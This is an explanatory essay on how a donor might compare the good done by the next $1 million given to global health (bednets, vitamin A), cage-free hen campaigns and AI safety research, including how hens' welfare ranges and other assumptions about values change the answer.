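# AI safety, global health or animal welfare: comparing what the next dollar does, and how worldview assumptions decide the answer

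## What is being compared, and the steps of the comparison

Donors who want their money to do as much good as possible have to choose among causes as well as charities. In effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the best ways of helping others, the choice is often between global health, animal welfare and AI safety, which aims to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. These causes are hard to compare because their results have so little in common: a child survives malaria, a hen leaves a cage, or a disaster becomes slightly less likely.

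An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, illustrates the difficulty. Julian Hazell had written an essay, *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), about making AI grants at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. On 31 March 2026 Tony Senanayake, a reader from outside the field, asked in response whether global health and animal advocacy were less neglected than AI safety and so offered fewer chances of outsized returns.

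Hazell answered the next day that it depends on what "neglected" means. Global health and animal welfare probably get less of effective altruism's attention and talent than AI safety does. But of all the money society spends, global health gets by far the most, AI safety much less, and farmed animal welfare much less again. On outsized returns, Hazell said it "really depends on your worldview", and called this "kind of a lame answer". Hazell thought both sides had plenty of good opportunities, and that those in global health and farmed animal welfare would still be exciting if Hazell stopped believing in the importance of AI safety.

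"It depends" is probably correct, but a donor can't act on it without knowing which assumptions the answer depends on and how much each one changes the result.

### What the money buys

In global health, money buys cheap goods in large numbers. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* (2025) that an insecticide-treated bednet costs about $6 and a year of vitamin A supplements for a child costs about $2. Nets keep malaria-carrying mosquitoes off people while they sleep, and the supplements protect children whose vitamin A deficiency makes them vulnerable to infection. Saving a life costs far more than a net because most people who receive one would have survived without it. For the nets it funded in 2022–2024, GiveWell estimates an average of $5,500 per life saved, or roughly 900 nets. Many high-quality studies support both programmes.

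Money for animals mostly buys pressure on companies. The Humane League, a charity that works mainly on chickens, persuades food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, then presses them until they do. It talks to the companies directly and, where talking fails, organises petitions, protests and social media campaigns. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated in *The Humane League* (2025) that holding companies to their pledges helps about 11 hens per dollar, but called the figure highly uncertain. Counting the hens in a company's supply chain is much easier than telling how many of them would have left their cages anyway.

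AI safety money pays for research, policy work and training. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. FAR.AI, a research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it would use the money to expand its research and bring more people into the field. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered grants, typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, for work on law, international coordination, strategic analysis and the technical side of regulation. The results of this work can't be counted like nets or hens, because a research paper saves nobody directly. If it helps, it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and nobody can observe that change.

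### The terms of the comparison

A donor adds to money others have already given, so what matters is the marginal return, which is the good done by the next dollar given to an area, rather than the average return, which is the total good done there divided by the total dollars spent. Funders tend to take the best opportunities first, so the marginal return usually falls as an area receives more money, a pattern economists call diminishing returns.

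Childhood vaccination shows how large the gap can become. According to *How to make a difference*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. The cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. Vaccines still work as well as they did, but large organisations such as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, have taken up most of the cheap opportunities. A donor who judged by vaccination's overall record would badly overestimate what another dollar could do.

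Cage-free campaigns may be going the same way. According to The Humane League's *Annual Report 2025*, companies have fulfilled 92% of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier, but the companies that moved early were probably the most willing. Over 40% of all pledges were due in 2025, and Animal Charity Evaluators found that most of the companies behind those pledges were not reporting progress.

The donor needs a common unit to compare nets, hens and AI research. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy human life lost to death or illness. A child who dies with 50 healthy years ahead loses 50 DALYs. Illness counts in proportion to its severity, so ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health comes to two DALYs. The good a programme does is measured in the DALYs it averts.

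Many of the benefits are uncertain, and expected value is the standard way to handle this. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a $1 million grant has a one in a thousand chance of averting 20 million DALYs and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 20,000 DALYs averted, but this calculation doesn't settle whether a donor should value the grant as much as one that is certain to avert 20,000.

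A worldview is a set of moral and empirical assumptions about whose welfare counts, how likely an AI catastrophe is, and how to treat risk. Hazell's phrase "depends on your worldview" refers to all of these assumptions.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists have a well-known shortcut for choosing among causes. They ask how large a problem is (scale), how few resources go to it already (neglectedness) and how much progress more resources would bring (tractability, or solvability). The informal version is a checklist. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into an equation:

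good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three brackets are scale, tractability and neglectedness. The middle terms cancel, so the product is the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness can matter a lot because an extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million but a 1% increase for one that spends $100 million.

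This example uses two invented problems, A and B, each of which causes 1 million DALYs worldwide. In the table, the gains are spread evenly over a doubling of current spending.

| | Current spending | Share solved by doubling it | DALYs averted by doubling it | DALYs averted per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | $100 million | 10% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Problem B, if as tractable as A | $10 million | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
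| Problem B, if much harder than A | $10 million | 0.5% | 5,000 | 500 |

If B is as tractable as A, its neglect means the next dollar does ten times as much good there as in A. But B may get so little money because other funders looked into it and found that little works, in which case the next dollar does half as much good there as in A. A donor who sees only the spending column can't tell these cases apart.

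Ageing, for example, is a large problem that is neglected partly because many scientists believe it is very hard to solve. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to it in some way, and only a tiny number of institutes work on its causes.

An essay on the same forum, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, expresses the objection as a simple model. The marginal return of a cause is (p + u) ÷ r, where p is the importance and tractability that the donor can see, u is whatever the donor can't see, and r is the money others already give. If other funders spread their money at random, a low r suggests a high marginal return. If they know something about u, a low r is partly a sign that u is low. In the extreme case, where all the other funders are well informed and share the donor's values, they shift money until every funded cause has the same marginal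 return, and neglectedness no longer helps the donor choose among those causes.

So the donor should look for areas that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good money can do there. The clearest such reason is a difference in values. A donor who cares far more than most people do about hens, or about future generations, should expect to find good opportunities, since few others have looked for them. This is a decent argument for both animal welfare and AI safety, but it assumes that the donor is right and most other people are wrong about whose welfare counts.

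The assumption of diminishing returns also has exceptions. Broi questions it in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, as part of a wider criticism that effective altruism neglects large institutions. A bill needs a majority, so the money that wins the last few votes can achieve more than all the money before it. This matters much more for AI policy and animal welfare laws than for bednets. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can rise while a field has fewer than about 100 people, but expects them to fall across broad areas.

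A more practical problem is that the shortcut rates whole areas, while donors fund particular projects. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out in *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that an area can score well on all three factors and still contain projects that achieve little or even do harm. GiveWell compares health programmes with one another, and Animal Charity Evaluators does similar work for animal charities. Davis knows of no equivalent body that compares the two fields with each other, let alone with AI.

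Rethink Priorities (2026) estimated that only 2% of effective altruism's prioritisation effort in 2025 went to comparing particular opportunities across causes. The other 98% went to ranking broad areas or ranking projects within one area. The estimate is based on a rough count of staff time at ten organisations. About four of some 220 full-time posts were spent on comparing opportunities across causes, and most of those four were at Rethink Priorities itself. The organisation also has an interest in the finding, since it published the figure while launching a fund that divides donations among the three areas. Even so, the count would have to be several times too low for cross-cause comparison to be common.

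### The steps for a donor with $1 million

Imagine a donor with $1 million who has no prior loyalty to any of the three areas. The comparison then goes in this order:

1. Set a benchmark in global health, where the evidence is best. In round numbers, $5,000 saves a life and each life saved is worth 50 healthy years, so $1 million saves 200 lives and averts 10,000 DALYs.
2. Convert help for animals into DALYs. This takes an estimate of how many animals the money helps, by how much and for how long, and also a welfare range: how much better or worse an animal's life can go, moment by moment, as a fraction of the human range.
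3. Estimate what $1 million for AI safety does for people alive today, by multiplying the fall in the probability of a catastrophe by the healthy years at stake.
4. Correct all three estimates for present conditions. AI safety is absorbing far more money than it did two years ago (Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026), and powerful AI may change what a bednet or a cage-free pledge is worth.
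5. Decide how much the far future counts, including people who will never be born if humanity dies out.
6. Decide how to treat long shots, and projects that might do harm.
7. Divide the money among worldviews, if more than one still seems plausible.

Some of the comparison rests on questions of fact that more evidence could settle or at least narrow, such as what a net costs, how many children it saves, whether companies keep their pledges and how fast returns fall as money arrives. The benchmark and the corrections are therefore mostly factual. But the benchmark also involves a moral choice, because counting in DALYs gives more weight to saving a small child than to saving a grandparent.

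The AI estimate is also a matter of fact, but it is hard to test. A grant either lowers the chance of catastrophe or it doesn't, yet nobody can run a trial across many worlds to find out, and feedback from an actual catastrophe would come too late to be useful. The donor has to rely on forecasts and argument.

Comparisons involving animals or the far future raise both factual and moral questions. A donor can learn something about what a hen feels from biology and the study of behaviour, but whether a hen's suffering matters as much as equal suffering in a human is a moral question. Whether humanity would survive for long after getting through this century is a factual question, though no one alive will see the answer, but how much to care about people in the year 3000 is a moral one.

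The treatment of risk and the division among worldviews depend mainly on values and on views about what is rational when unsure. A donor who would take 200 lives saved for certain over one chance in a thousand of saving 400,000 has made no mistake about the facts. Two donors who disagree about whether food companies keep their promises can check the companies' records, and one of them ought to change their mind. If they disagree about whether hens matter morally, they could agree on every record and still send the $1 million to different places.

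## Setting the benchmark: what a dollar buys in global health

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The money goes to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that buys nets and checks whether they reach people. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) puts the expected number of deaths averted at 67,000, or roughly $4,100 per life. The cost of the nets is easy to find, and most of the work behind the estimate is in judging what would have happened without them.

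### From a net to a life saved

GiveWell has published a fuller calculation for nets in Nigeria, which were part of a grant it approved in December 2024. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* page on that grant shows what $1 million would do:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Children under five reached | $1,000,000 ÷ $20.20 | 49,500 |
| Those who would not have slept under a net anyway | 78% of 49,500 | 38,500 |
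| Years of protection | 38,500 × 1.2 | 46,000 |
| Malaria deaths expected in those years without the nets | 0.68% of 46,000 | 310 |
| Deaths averted | 55% of 310 | 170 |

This comes to about $5,900 for each young child saved. A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver, but reaching a child costs $20 because campaigns supply whole households and some nets go unused.

The death rate of 0.68% is an estimate for the places where the nets will go. GiveWell combines several international estimates and adjusts them for the region, for nets people already have, and for other protection such as vaccines. This step matters more than any other. GiveWell's range for the rate runs from 0.34% to 1.02%, and the same $1 million averts about 85 deaths at the low end and about 255 at the high end.

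The 55% comes from trials, most of them done elsewhere. GiveWell thinks full, effective coverage cuts young children's malaria deaths by 68%, but it uses lower figures for actual campaigns. In DRC, those figures range from 24% to 56%, depending on the location. The trial effect is uncertain, but less so than the local death rate. Using either end of GiveWell's range for the effect in Nigeria, 44% to 66%, would change the result by only a fifth.

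Nets also protect older children and adults, which lowers the cost per life saved. But some of the money may replace what other funders would have spent, so GiveWell takes off 15%. After these two corrections, the final figure for Nigeria is about $4,300 per life.

The effect on other funders is much easier to see in DRC. The new grant buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only 46 million extra. Without the grant, the Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets there. It will now spend that money mostly on delivering AMF's nets. Each extra net therefore costs about $6. Malaria kills 0.88% of young children a year in DRC, and only about a quarter of children would sleep under a net without a campaign, so the extra nets do a lot of good.

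### Weighing lives against income

Cost per life saved is enough to compare nets with malaria medicine, but not to compare either with a programme that gives people cash. GiveWell therefore uses a common scale, on which one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption (the goods and services they use) for a year. GiveWell (2025) assigns 134 units to saving a five-year-old, 84 to saving a newborn and 86 to saving a forty-year-old. It assigns 2.3 units to preventing a year's worth of full disability.

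GiveWell then compares each grant with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to very poor people, counting only their extra consumption. It estimates that this cash does about 0.003 units of good per dollar, so doubling a poor person's consumption for a year costs around $330. It rates the Nigerian nets at 15 times this benchmark and the DRC nets at 16 times.

These weights have changed a lot. In early 2019 they came from GiveWell's staff, who put a child's life at 48 units and an adult's at 85. A survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya then suggested much higher values for lives, especially children's, and GiveWell moved both to 100. It later adjusted them by age after consulting about 70 of its largest donors. One problem with the Ghana and Kenya survey is that many respondents refused to trade a life for any number of cash transfers, according to IDinsight's *Advancing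 the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. GiveWell calls its current approach unsatisfactory.

Income gains in later life, which may follow from avoiding malaria in childhood, make up about 30% of the modelled benefits of nets in Nigeria. If a donor doubles the weight on income, the nets fall from 15 times the cash yardstick to about 10, because the value of cash doubles but only the income share of the nets' benefits does. Returning only the weight for a child's life to its 2019 level brings them down to about 11. A drop of that size could change a choice between nets and a good income programme, but the weights don't affect how many children survive.

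### Deriving the benchmark

At $5,000 per life and 50 healthy years per life, the benchmark is $100 per DALY. The 50 years closely match GiveWell's weights. In the Nigerian calculation, GiveWell values the life of a child under five at 116 units. At 2.3 units per healthy year, that is almost exactly 50 years. GiveWell deliberately gives the youngest children less weight than their remaining years would imply, so 50 years may look low for a small child.

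Other conventions give different answers. An older forum post, *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets*, gives about 80 DALYs per life saved if future years count in full, but about 30 if each year counts 3% less than the one before. At $5,000 per life, $1 million would avert 16,000 DALYs without this discount or 6,000 with it. This choice changes the benchmark more than the difference in cost between nets in Nigeria and DRC does.

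GiveWell's estimates for individual programmes are both above and below $5,000. GiveWell (2021; guide last updated November 2025) calculated the averages in this table using grants from 2022–2024 and rounded them up to the nearest $500.

| | Cost per life | Lives saved by $1 million | DALYs averted, at 50 per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | $5,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Nets in DRC, 2026 grant | $4,100 | 240 | 12,000 |
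| Nets, average | $5,500 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Vaccination incentives, average | $4,500 | 220 | 11,000 |
| Malaria medicine, average | $4,000 | 250 | 12,500 |
| Vitamin A, average | $3,500 | 290 | 14,500 |

Individual grants vary widely around these averages. GiveWell estimated a cost of $880 per death averted for one vitamin A grant and $6,600 for another, the latter on its *Helen Keller Intl* page from December 2024. Even so, the benchmark slightly understates the cost-effectiveness of most of what GiveWell funds.

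This estimate may overstate what the next dollar does. GiveWell only funds programmes above a minimum score, which it sets so that it expects to have enough money for all of them. If it does, extra money goes to programmes near the minimum, which GiveWell lowered in 2026 from 8 times the yardstick to 6. Donors can't avoid this by picking the best charity, because giving that charity $1 million frees $1 million of GiveWell's money for the next opportunity down the list.

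If we scale down from the DRC grant, a similar programme at 6 times the yardstick would cost about $11,000 per life saved, so $1 million would save about 90 lives and avert 4,500 DALYs. This leaves out income and non-fatal illness, which the score includes. Counting all the benefits and converting them at 2.3 units per healthy year gives about 7,800 DALYs.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives a more favourable conversion. It puts the funder's own minimum for health grants at one healthy year per $100, the same price as in the benchmark, and equates this with roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's yardstick. On that conversion, $1 million at GiveWell's minimum averts about 13,000 DALYs. So 10,000 DALYs averted is a reasonable round number for the next $1 million, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

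### The case for high returns

The trial evidence on vitamin A is far better than what most charities of any kind have. Researchers have run 11 large randomised trials that measured deaths directly, and GiveWell researcher Stephan Guyenet knows of only one other global health programme, bednets, with comparable evidence.

The results are also measurable while a programme is running. AMF surveys households 9, 18 and 27 months after a distribution to see whether people still have their nets and use them. In the DRC, these checks and a national survey showed that nets wear out faster than the campaigns replace them. GiveWell responded by offering to pay for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces. Few funders of policy work or research get feedback that specific.

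A dollar also does more because the recipients are poor. About $330 doubles consumption for someone living on the poverty line GiveWell uses, while doubling it for someone who spends $50,000 a year costs $50,000. Health is similar, because poor countries still have many deaths that cheap goods can prevent.

Early in 2025 the United States froze aid payments, ended projects and cut its malaria programme, leaving new funding gaps. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* lists 25 grants, worth $53 million, that responded directly to the cuts, with more than half of the money going to malaria prevention. By July 2026 GiveWell had spent around another $50 million of its 2026 money on such gaps, including in HIV treatment and family planning. A clinic that still has its staff and patients but has lost its drug budget can do a great deal with a small grant.

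The cuts don't raise the return on every donation, though. GiveWell's Nigerian estimate predates them, and the four states it covered relied on the American malaria programme. With less American money available, a donation is less likely to displace it, but there may also be nobody to pay for delivering the nets. GiveWell also lowered its minimum score after the cuts, because it expected its own funding to grow. The cuts created some excellent opportunities, but they don't seem to have made GiveWell's last dollar do more good.

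### Objections and replies

**Global health still has large funding gaps despite its large budgets.** Governments and big funders already cover some of the best opportunities, such as childhood vaccines, but malaria nets remain underfunded. The Global Fund gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has about 11% of the world's malaria deaths and few other funders. Without GiveWell's grant, about 16 of the DRC's 26 provinces would probably have had no mass net campaign in 2027–2029. The Against Malaria Foundation estimates that full net coverage in 20 key countries needs at least $1 billion more a year.

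This answers the objection for now, but less well for the future. GiveWell is paying for about two thirds of the DRC's next round of campaigns, and it lists as a major uncertainty whether other funders may come to rely on that and spend their money elsewhere. Its deduction in the Nigerian calculation covers money displaced from the campaigns themselves, but not longer-term changes in what other funders do.

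GiveWell (2026) also plans to investigate why malaria hasn't declined despite more than $1 billion of its own funding for prevention. The question is worth asking before spending more, but a flat death toll doesn't show that the nets failed, because deaths might have risen without them.

**Trial results may not carry over.** Vitamin A is the clearest case. The trials found 19% fewer deaths among young children, but most of them date from the 1980s and 1990s, when measles and vitamin A deficiency were more common. A very large later trial in India found a reduction of only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Evidence also suggests that disappointing trials went unpublished, and one statistical correction for this halves the estimated effect.

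GiveWell replies that its estimates already include a much smaller effect. It now expects vitamin A to reduce deaths by 1% to 11%, depending on the place, with a median of 4%. The supplements cost so little that GiveWell's most recent grant to Helen Keller Intl, a charity that delivers them, still scores 25 times the yardstick. The programme can therefore lose most of its trial effect and remain a very good buy, provided the charity works in the right places.

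GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how its researchers checked the effect of nets within DRC, using the fact that provinces received them at different times. Infections fell after net campaigns by about as much as GiveWell had predicted. Deaths are harder to measure. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports 16% lower mortality among children born in the year after a campaign, but the margin of error includes zero. This result fits GiveWell's model and adds some confidence, but it wouldn't prove on its own that the nets saved lives.

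GiveWell's main calculation covers only a few benefits, and GiveWell uses a good deal of judgement to estimate the rest. In Nigeria, for example, it raises the score by 53% to account for benefits and downsides outside that calculation. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough".

Cash transfers show how large an omission can be. After new research, GiveWell rates the charity GiveDirectly's cash programme at three to four times its earlier estimate. If the estimate for something as simple as handing out money can be that far off, a donor shouldn't read much into the difference between 15 and 16 times the yardstick.

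GiveWell's defence is that it uses the numbers to find large differences and also considers factors such as a charity's track record. The known omissions from the benchmark mostly make it understate the good a dollar does. Because it counts only lives saved, it leaves out higher incomes later on and the suffering and medical bills caused by non-fatal malaria. Other omissions could raise or lower the estimate, such as how powerful AI might change the length or quality of the lives saved.

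### A value is not a price

The benchmark's $5,000 per life and the value of a statistical life in rich countries, about $10 million, measure different things, though people sometimes compare them.

The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists get such figures by asking people directly or by looking at how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. The $5,000, by contrast, is the cost of saving a life through an unusually cheap programme.

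Someone who confuses the two may conclude that charities value a poor child's life at one two-thousandth of a rich person's, or that any project that saves lives for $1 million each must be a bargain for a donor. Such a project could well be a bargain for a rich country's government, which has reason to spend up to $10 million per life on protecting its own citizens, but the donor could save 200 lives with the same $1 million.

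GiveWell values saving a five-year-old's life at 134 units, which is as much good as giving about $45,000 in cash to very poor people. Saving a life through nets in DRC costs about $4,100, so nets are a good buy.

The same distinction applies to AI safety. An economist can use the value of a statistical life to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing an AI catastrophe, and may well be right. But a donor choosing between AI safety and bednets needs to know what it costs to save a life through AI safety, to compare that with $5,000.

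## Converting help for animals into the same unit

A cage-free campaign doesn't save any lives. The hens still go to slaughter, but until then they live in barns or aviaries instead of cages, so all the good lies in how their lives feel. Turning this into DALYs takes five numbers:

DALYs averted per dollar = hens helped per dollar × years per hen × share of the welfare range gained × probability of sentience × welfare range

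Sentience is the capacity to feel things such as pain and pleasure. Company records and studies of hens provide evidence for the first three numbers. The last two concern how a hen's feelings compare with a human's, which nobody can measure directly.

### How many hens a dollar helps

Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that The Humane League's pressure on companies helps 11 hens per dollar, with a range of 2 to 44. The evaluators had little evidence on how much sooner companies switch because of this pressure, so they used very rough guesses and gave the calculation only moderate weight in their review.

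The Humane League's own estimate, in *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns*, is much lower, at about two hens per dollar for 2015–2024. The charity started with the hens covered by pledges it had worked on and counted only the share that had left their cages. It then took credit for half of these, since other groups had worked on the same pledges, and divided by the cost of the campaigns. It hasn't published the underlying data.

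Much of the gap between 2 and 11 comes from how the two estimates treat time. Suppose a company's suppliers keep a million hens, and a campaign makes them go cage-free ten years sooner. That adds up to ten million hen-years outside cages, but The Humane League counts the million hens once. It believes hens have almost no chance of leaving cages without campaigns, so it sees no later date when they would have left anyway. If that's true, though, the benefit should last longer than ten years, perhaps until people stop farming hens.

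Rethink Priorities combined the two estimates to get a figure for its cross-cause fund. It assumed that the campaigns helped 6 to 15 times as many hens as The Humane League had counted, because they made the change happen sooner. It then cut the result by 70%, because it thought a dollar in 2026 would probably do much less than the average dollar did from 2015 to 2024. These adjustments turned 2 hens per dollar into a range of 3.6 to 9. Rethink Priorities gave equal weight to this range and Animal Charity Evaluators' range, and arrived at 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

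The 70% cut was a rough guess, and it applied to only one of the two estimates. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a donor needs an estimate for the next dollar. Rethink Priorities agreed, but replied that the best estimates it could find were averages of past spending. Cutting the other estimate by 70% as well would lower the combined figure to about 5 hens per dollar. That cut is probably too large, because Animal Charity Evaluators looked at recent work, but 10 hens may still be too high for the next dollar.

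Older estimates were far more favourable. The researcher Saulius Šimčikas first put chicken campaigns at 12 to 160 chicken-years per dollar. A later estimate was about 65 for 2019–2020 and around 2.5 times that for the previous few years. The methods differ, so the figures don't show a clear decline, but anyone still using the old ones is probably overestimating what a donation does now.

### How much better each hen's life gets

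A laying hen lives for perhaps a year and a half, so one year per hen is a reasonable round number. Counting animals without considering how long they live can mislead. Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that The Humane League's work on chickens raised for meat helps 46 birds per dollar, four times as many as its cage-free work. But these birds live for only a few weeks, and the work averts about 30 days of intense pain per dollar, compared with 88 for the cage-free work.

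Converting the share of the welfare range into DALYs is harder, because a DALY covers only the upper half of the human range, from a year that is neither good nor bad to a year in full health. The lower half runs from neutral down to the worst a life can be. Rethink Priorities assumes for simplicity that the two halves are equal. In its worked example, a caged hen is halfway between neutral and the worst possible, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way, so the switch gains a quarter of the lower half. If a hen's range is 10% of a human's, each year a hen spends cage-free instead of caged averts 0.025 DALYs.

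Those positions are illustrative. The donor's calculation here uses a smaller gain of one tenth, also measured on the lower half of the range. A tenth of the whole range would count for twice as much.

Other evidence gives both smaller and larger gains. The 88 days of intense pain averted per dollar come to 8 days for each of the 11 hens. If intense pain is the worst a hen can feel, each hen gains only about 2% of the lower half of the scale over a year. But the worst pain may be much further from neutral than good health is, for hens as well as for people. Calculations that weight the worst pains very heavily can make a year outside a cage worth more than a year of happy hen life.

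The most detailed studies of hens' pain come from the Welfare Footprint Institute, which estimates how long birds spend in pain of each severity. In Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, three animal welfare scientists redid four of these estimates for chickens, and the institute's own figures were consistently cautious. This makes it less likely that the institute exaggerated the hours of pain, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the weights, which can change the result more than tenfold.

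### The break-even point

At 10 hens per dollar, $1 million helps 10 million hens. If each benefits for one year and gains a tenth of a full hen-year, the total is 1 million full hen-years. The bednet benchmark for the same money is 10,000 DALYs, so helping hens matches it if a full hen-year is worth 1% of a human one. That value is a hen's welfare range relative to a human's, multiplied by the probability that hens are sentient.

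The table shows what happens with other welfare ranges. The rows from Rethink Priorities already include the probability of sentience.

| Hen's welfare range, as a fraction of a human's | DALYs averted by $1 million | Compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (Rethink Priorities, 5th percentile) | 2,000 | 0.2 times |
| 0.0033 (neuron count) | 3,300 | 0.33 times |
| 0.01 (break-even) | 10,000 | 1 |
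| 0.332 (Rethink Priorities, median) | 332,000 | 33 times |
| 0.869 (Rethink Priorities, 95th percentile) | 869,000 | 87 times |

The choice of welfare range changes the answer by a factor of more than 400, while Rethink Priorities' estimates of hens per dollar vary by a factor of eight. The size of the gain could matter nearly as much as the welfare range. If we use Animal Charity Evaluators' estimate of days of intense pain, instead of 10 hens per dollar and a gain of a tenth, the break-even welfare range rises to about 4%, and the median welfare range gives 8 times the benchmark rather than 33. If we give the worst pains a very heavy weight, the break-even point falls below 0.1%, and helping hens does more per dollar than the benchmark even with a welfare range based on neuron count.

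The probability of sentience matters much less. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for a probability below 0.3, and multiplying the median by 0.3 would still leave hens at about 10 times the benchmark.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* for its fund keeps the probability that an animal is sentient separate from its welfare range. Helping a hen that has a 50% chance of feeling as much as a human and a 50% chance of feeling nothing has the same expected value as helping a hen that certainly feels half as much as a human. But the first is a gamble, so a donor who dislikes gambles may treat them differently.

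### Where the welfare ranges come from

The median of 0.332 comes from Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which began in 2021 and was led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. The estimate assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain, so Rethink Priorities began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. Pleasure and pain may mark things as good or bad, let an animal compare different kinds of options, or help it learn. Each theory connects these feelings with traits that researchers can study, such as complex decision-making and a rich emotional life.

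The team then searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species. The traits included parental care, learning to avoid a food that caused sickness, and reversal learning, in which an animal stops doing something that used to bring a reward and does something else.

Reviewers judged how likely each species was to have each trait. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical document, converts a "likely yes" into a probability between 75% and 100%. Each run of the simulation picked a probability from that interval and used it to decide at random whether the animal had the trait. By default, the simulation treated traits with no evidence as absent.

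The team fed the results into several models and combined their outputs into a range for each species. It also adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more per second than humans do. The fastest flicker an animal can see may indicate how much it experiences per second. Finally, the team adjusted for the probability of sentience.

The result compares the intensity of feelings at a single moment. It doesn't mean that one person is worth three chickens, because people live far longer than hens. The difference in lifespan doesn't affect the donor's calculation, which counts years of improvement rather than whole lives.

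The weakest part is the step from traits to intensity. The models tend to give a hen a fairly large range if it has many of the traits on the list, but nobody knows how much intensity each trait adds. Rethink Priorities accepts that its results could change significantly if having a self-concept mattered ten times as much as parental care. It also recorded traits as only present or absent, so a hen's parental care counts the same as a human's.

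When compiling its table, Rethink Priorities found that scientists seldom publish evidence that an animal lacks a trait. The review therefore contains few negative results, which may inflate the estimates, although treating unknown traits as absent lowers them. Rethink Priorities thinks discounting the estimates by 25% to 50% might be reasonable, but not by 90%, and calls all its figures placeholders.

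The project later became a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, whose contributors include neuroscientists and comparative psychologists as well as philosophers. It uses the same basic method, but its welfare ranges differ from the 2023 ones. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer summarises the main finding as that many farmed animals can probably have pains that aren't much less intense than the worst human ones. This claim is more modest than a specific number, and a donor can find it plausible without trusting the figure of 0.332. If a hen's welfare range were only 0.1, $1 million spent on hens would still come to ten times the benchmark.

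### Counting neurons instead

Many people think a third of a human is far too high a value for a hen, and the usual alternative is to compare brains. Counting neurons in the cortex and its equivalent in birds makes about 300 years of chicken life equal to one year of human life. Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* lists several advantages of such counts, including that researchers can measure them and that they correlate to some extent with mental abilities that may matter morally.

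The objection is that more neurons needn't mean stronger feelings. A large brain uses many of its neurons for language, planning and fine control of the hands. An intelligent animal may need less intense pain, because it can work out what to avoid. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends combining neuron counts with other measures.

Commenting on the launch of Rethink Priorities' cross-cause fund, Grilo noted that the book's welfare ranges grow roughly with the number of neurons raised to the power of 0.188. At that rate, a brain with 1,000 times as many neurons has a welfare range less than four times as large, whereas a plain neuron count would make it 1,000 times as large. Grilo thinks the fund's donor quiz should offer weights at least as low as a plain count gives, which for a shrimp is about a millionth of a human's, because the quiz's options jump from animals not mattering at all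 to a shrimp counting for 0.1% of a human.

A donor who isn't sure which approach is right might average the estimates, weighting each by their confidence in it. Expected value then strongly favours the hens, because the high estimate is so much larger than the low one. With 90% confidence in the neuron count and 10% in Rethink Priorities' median, the average welfare range is about 0.036, and helping hens does 3.6 times as much good as the benchmark. Helping hens breaks even with the benchmark at only 2% confidence in the median.

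But averaging can favor either hens or bednets depending on the unit, even when the donor's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a hen's welfare range is a third of a human's or a three-hundredth. If a human counts as 1, the hen averages about 0.17, and $1 million for hens does 17 times as much good as the benchmark. If a hen counts as 1 instead, the human is worth either 3 or 300 hens, which averages about 150. That is above the break-even point of 100 hens, so bednets do more good.

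This is a version of the two envelopes problem. Critics of the Moral Weight Project argue that holding the human value fixed decided much of the outcome in advance. There is a fair case for fixing it, since people know their own pain directly and have to guess at a hen's. Fischer and colleagues also replied that if one theory implies that animals with large brains feel vastly more, another implies that they feel the same or less, and the theory with the biggest difference shouldn't decide everything. Neither reply fully solves the problem, which is a good reason not to let a small chance of a high welfare range decide the comparison.

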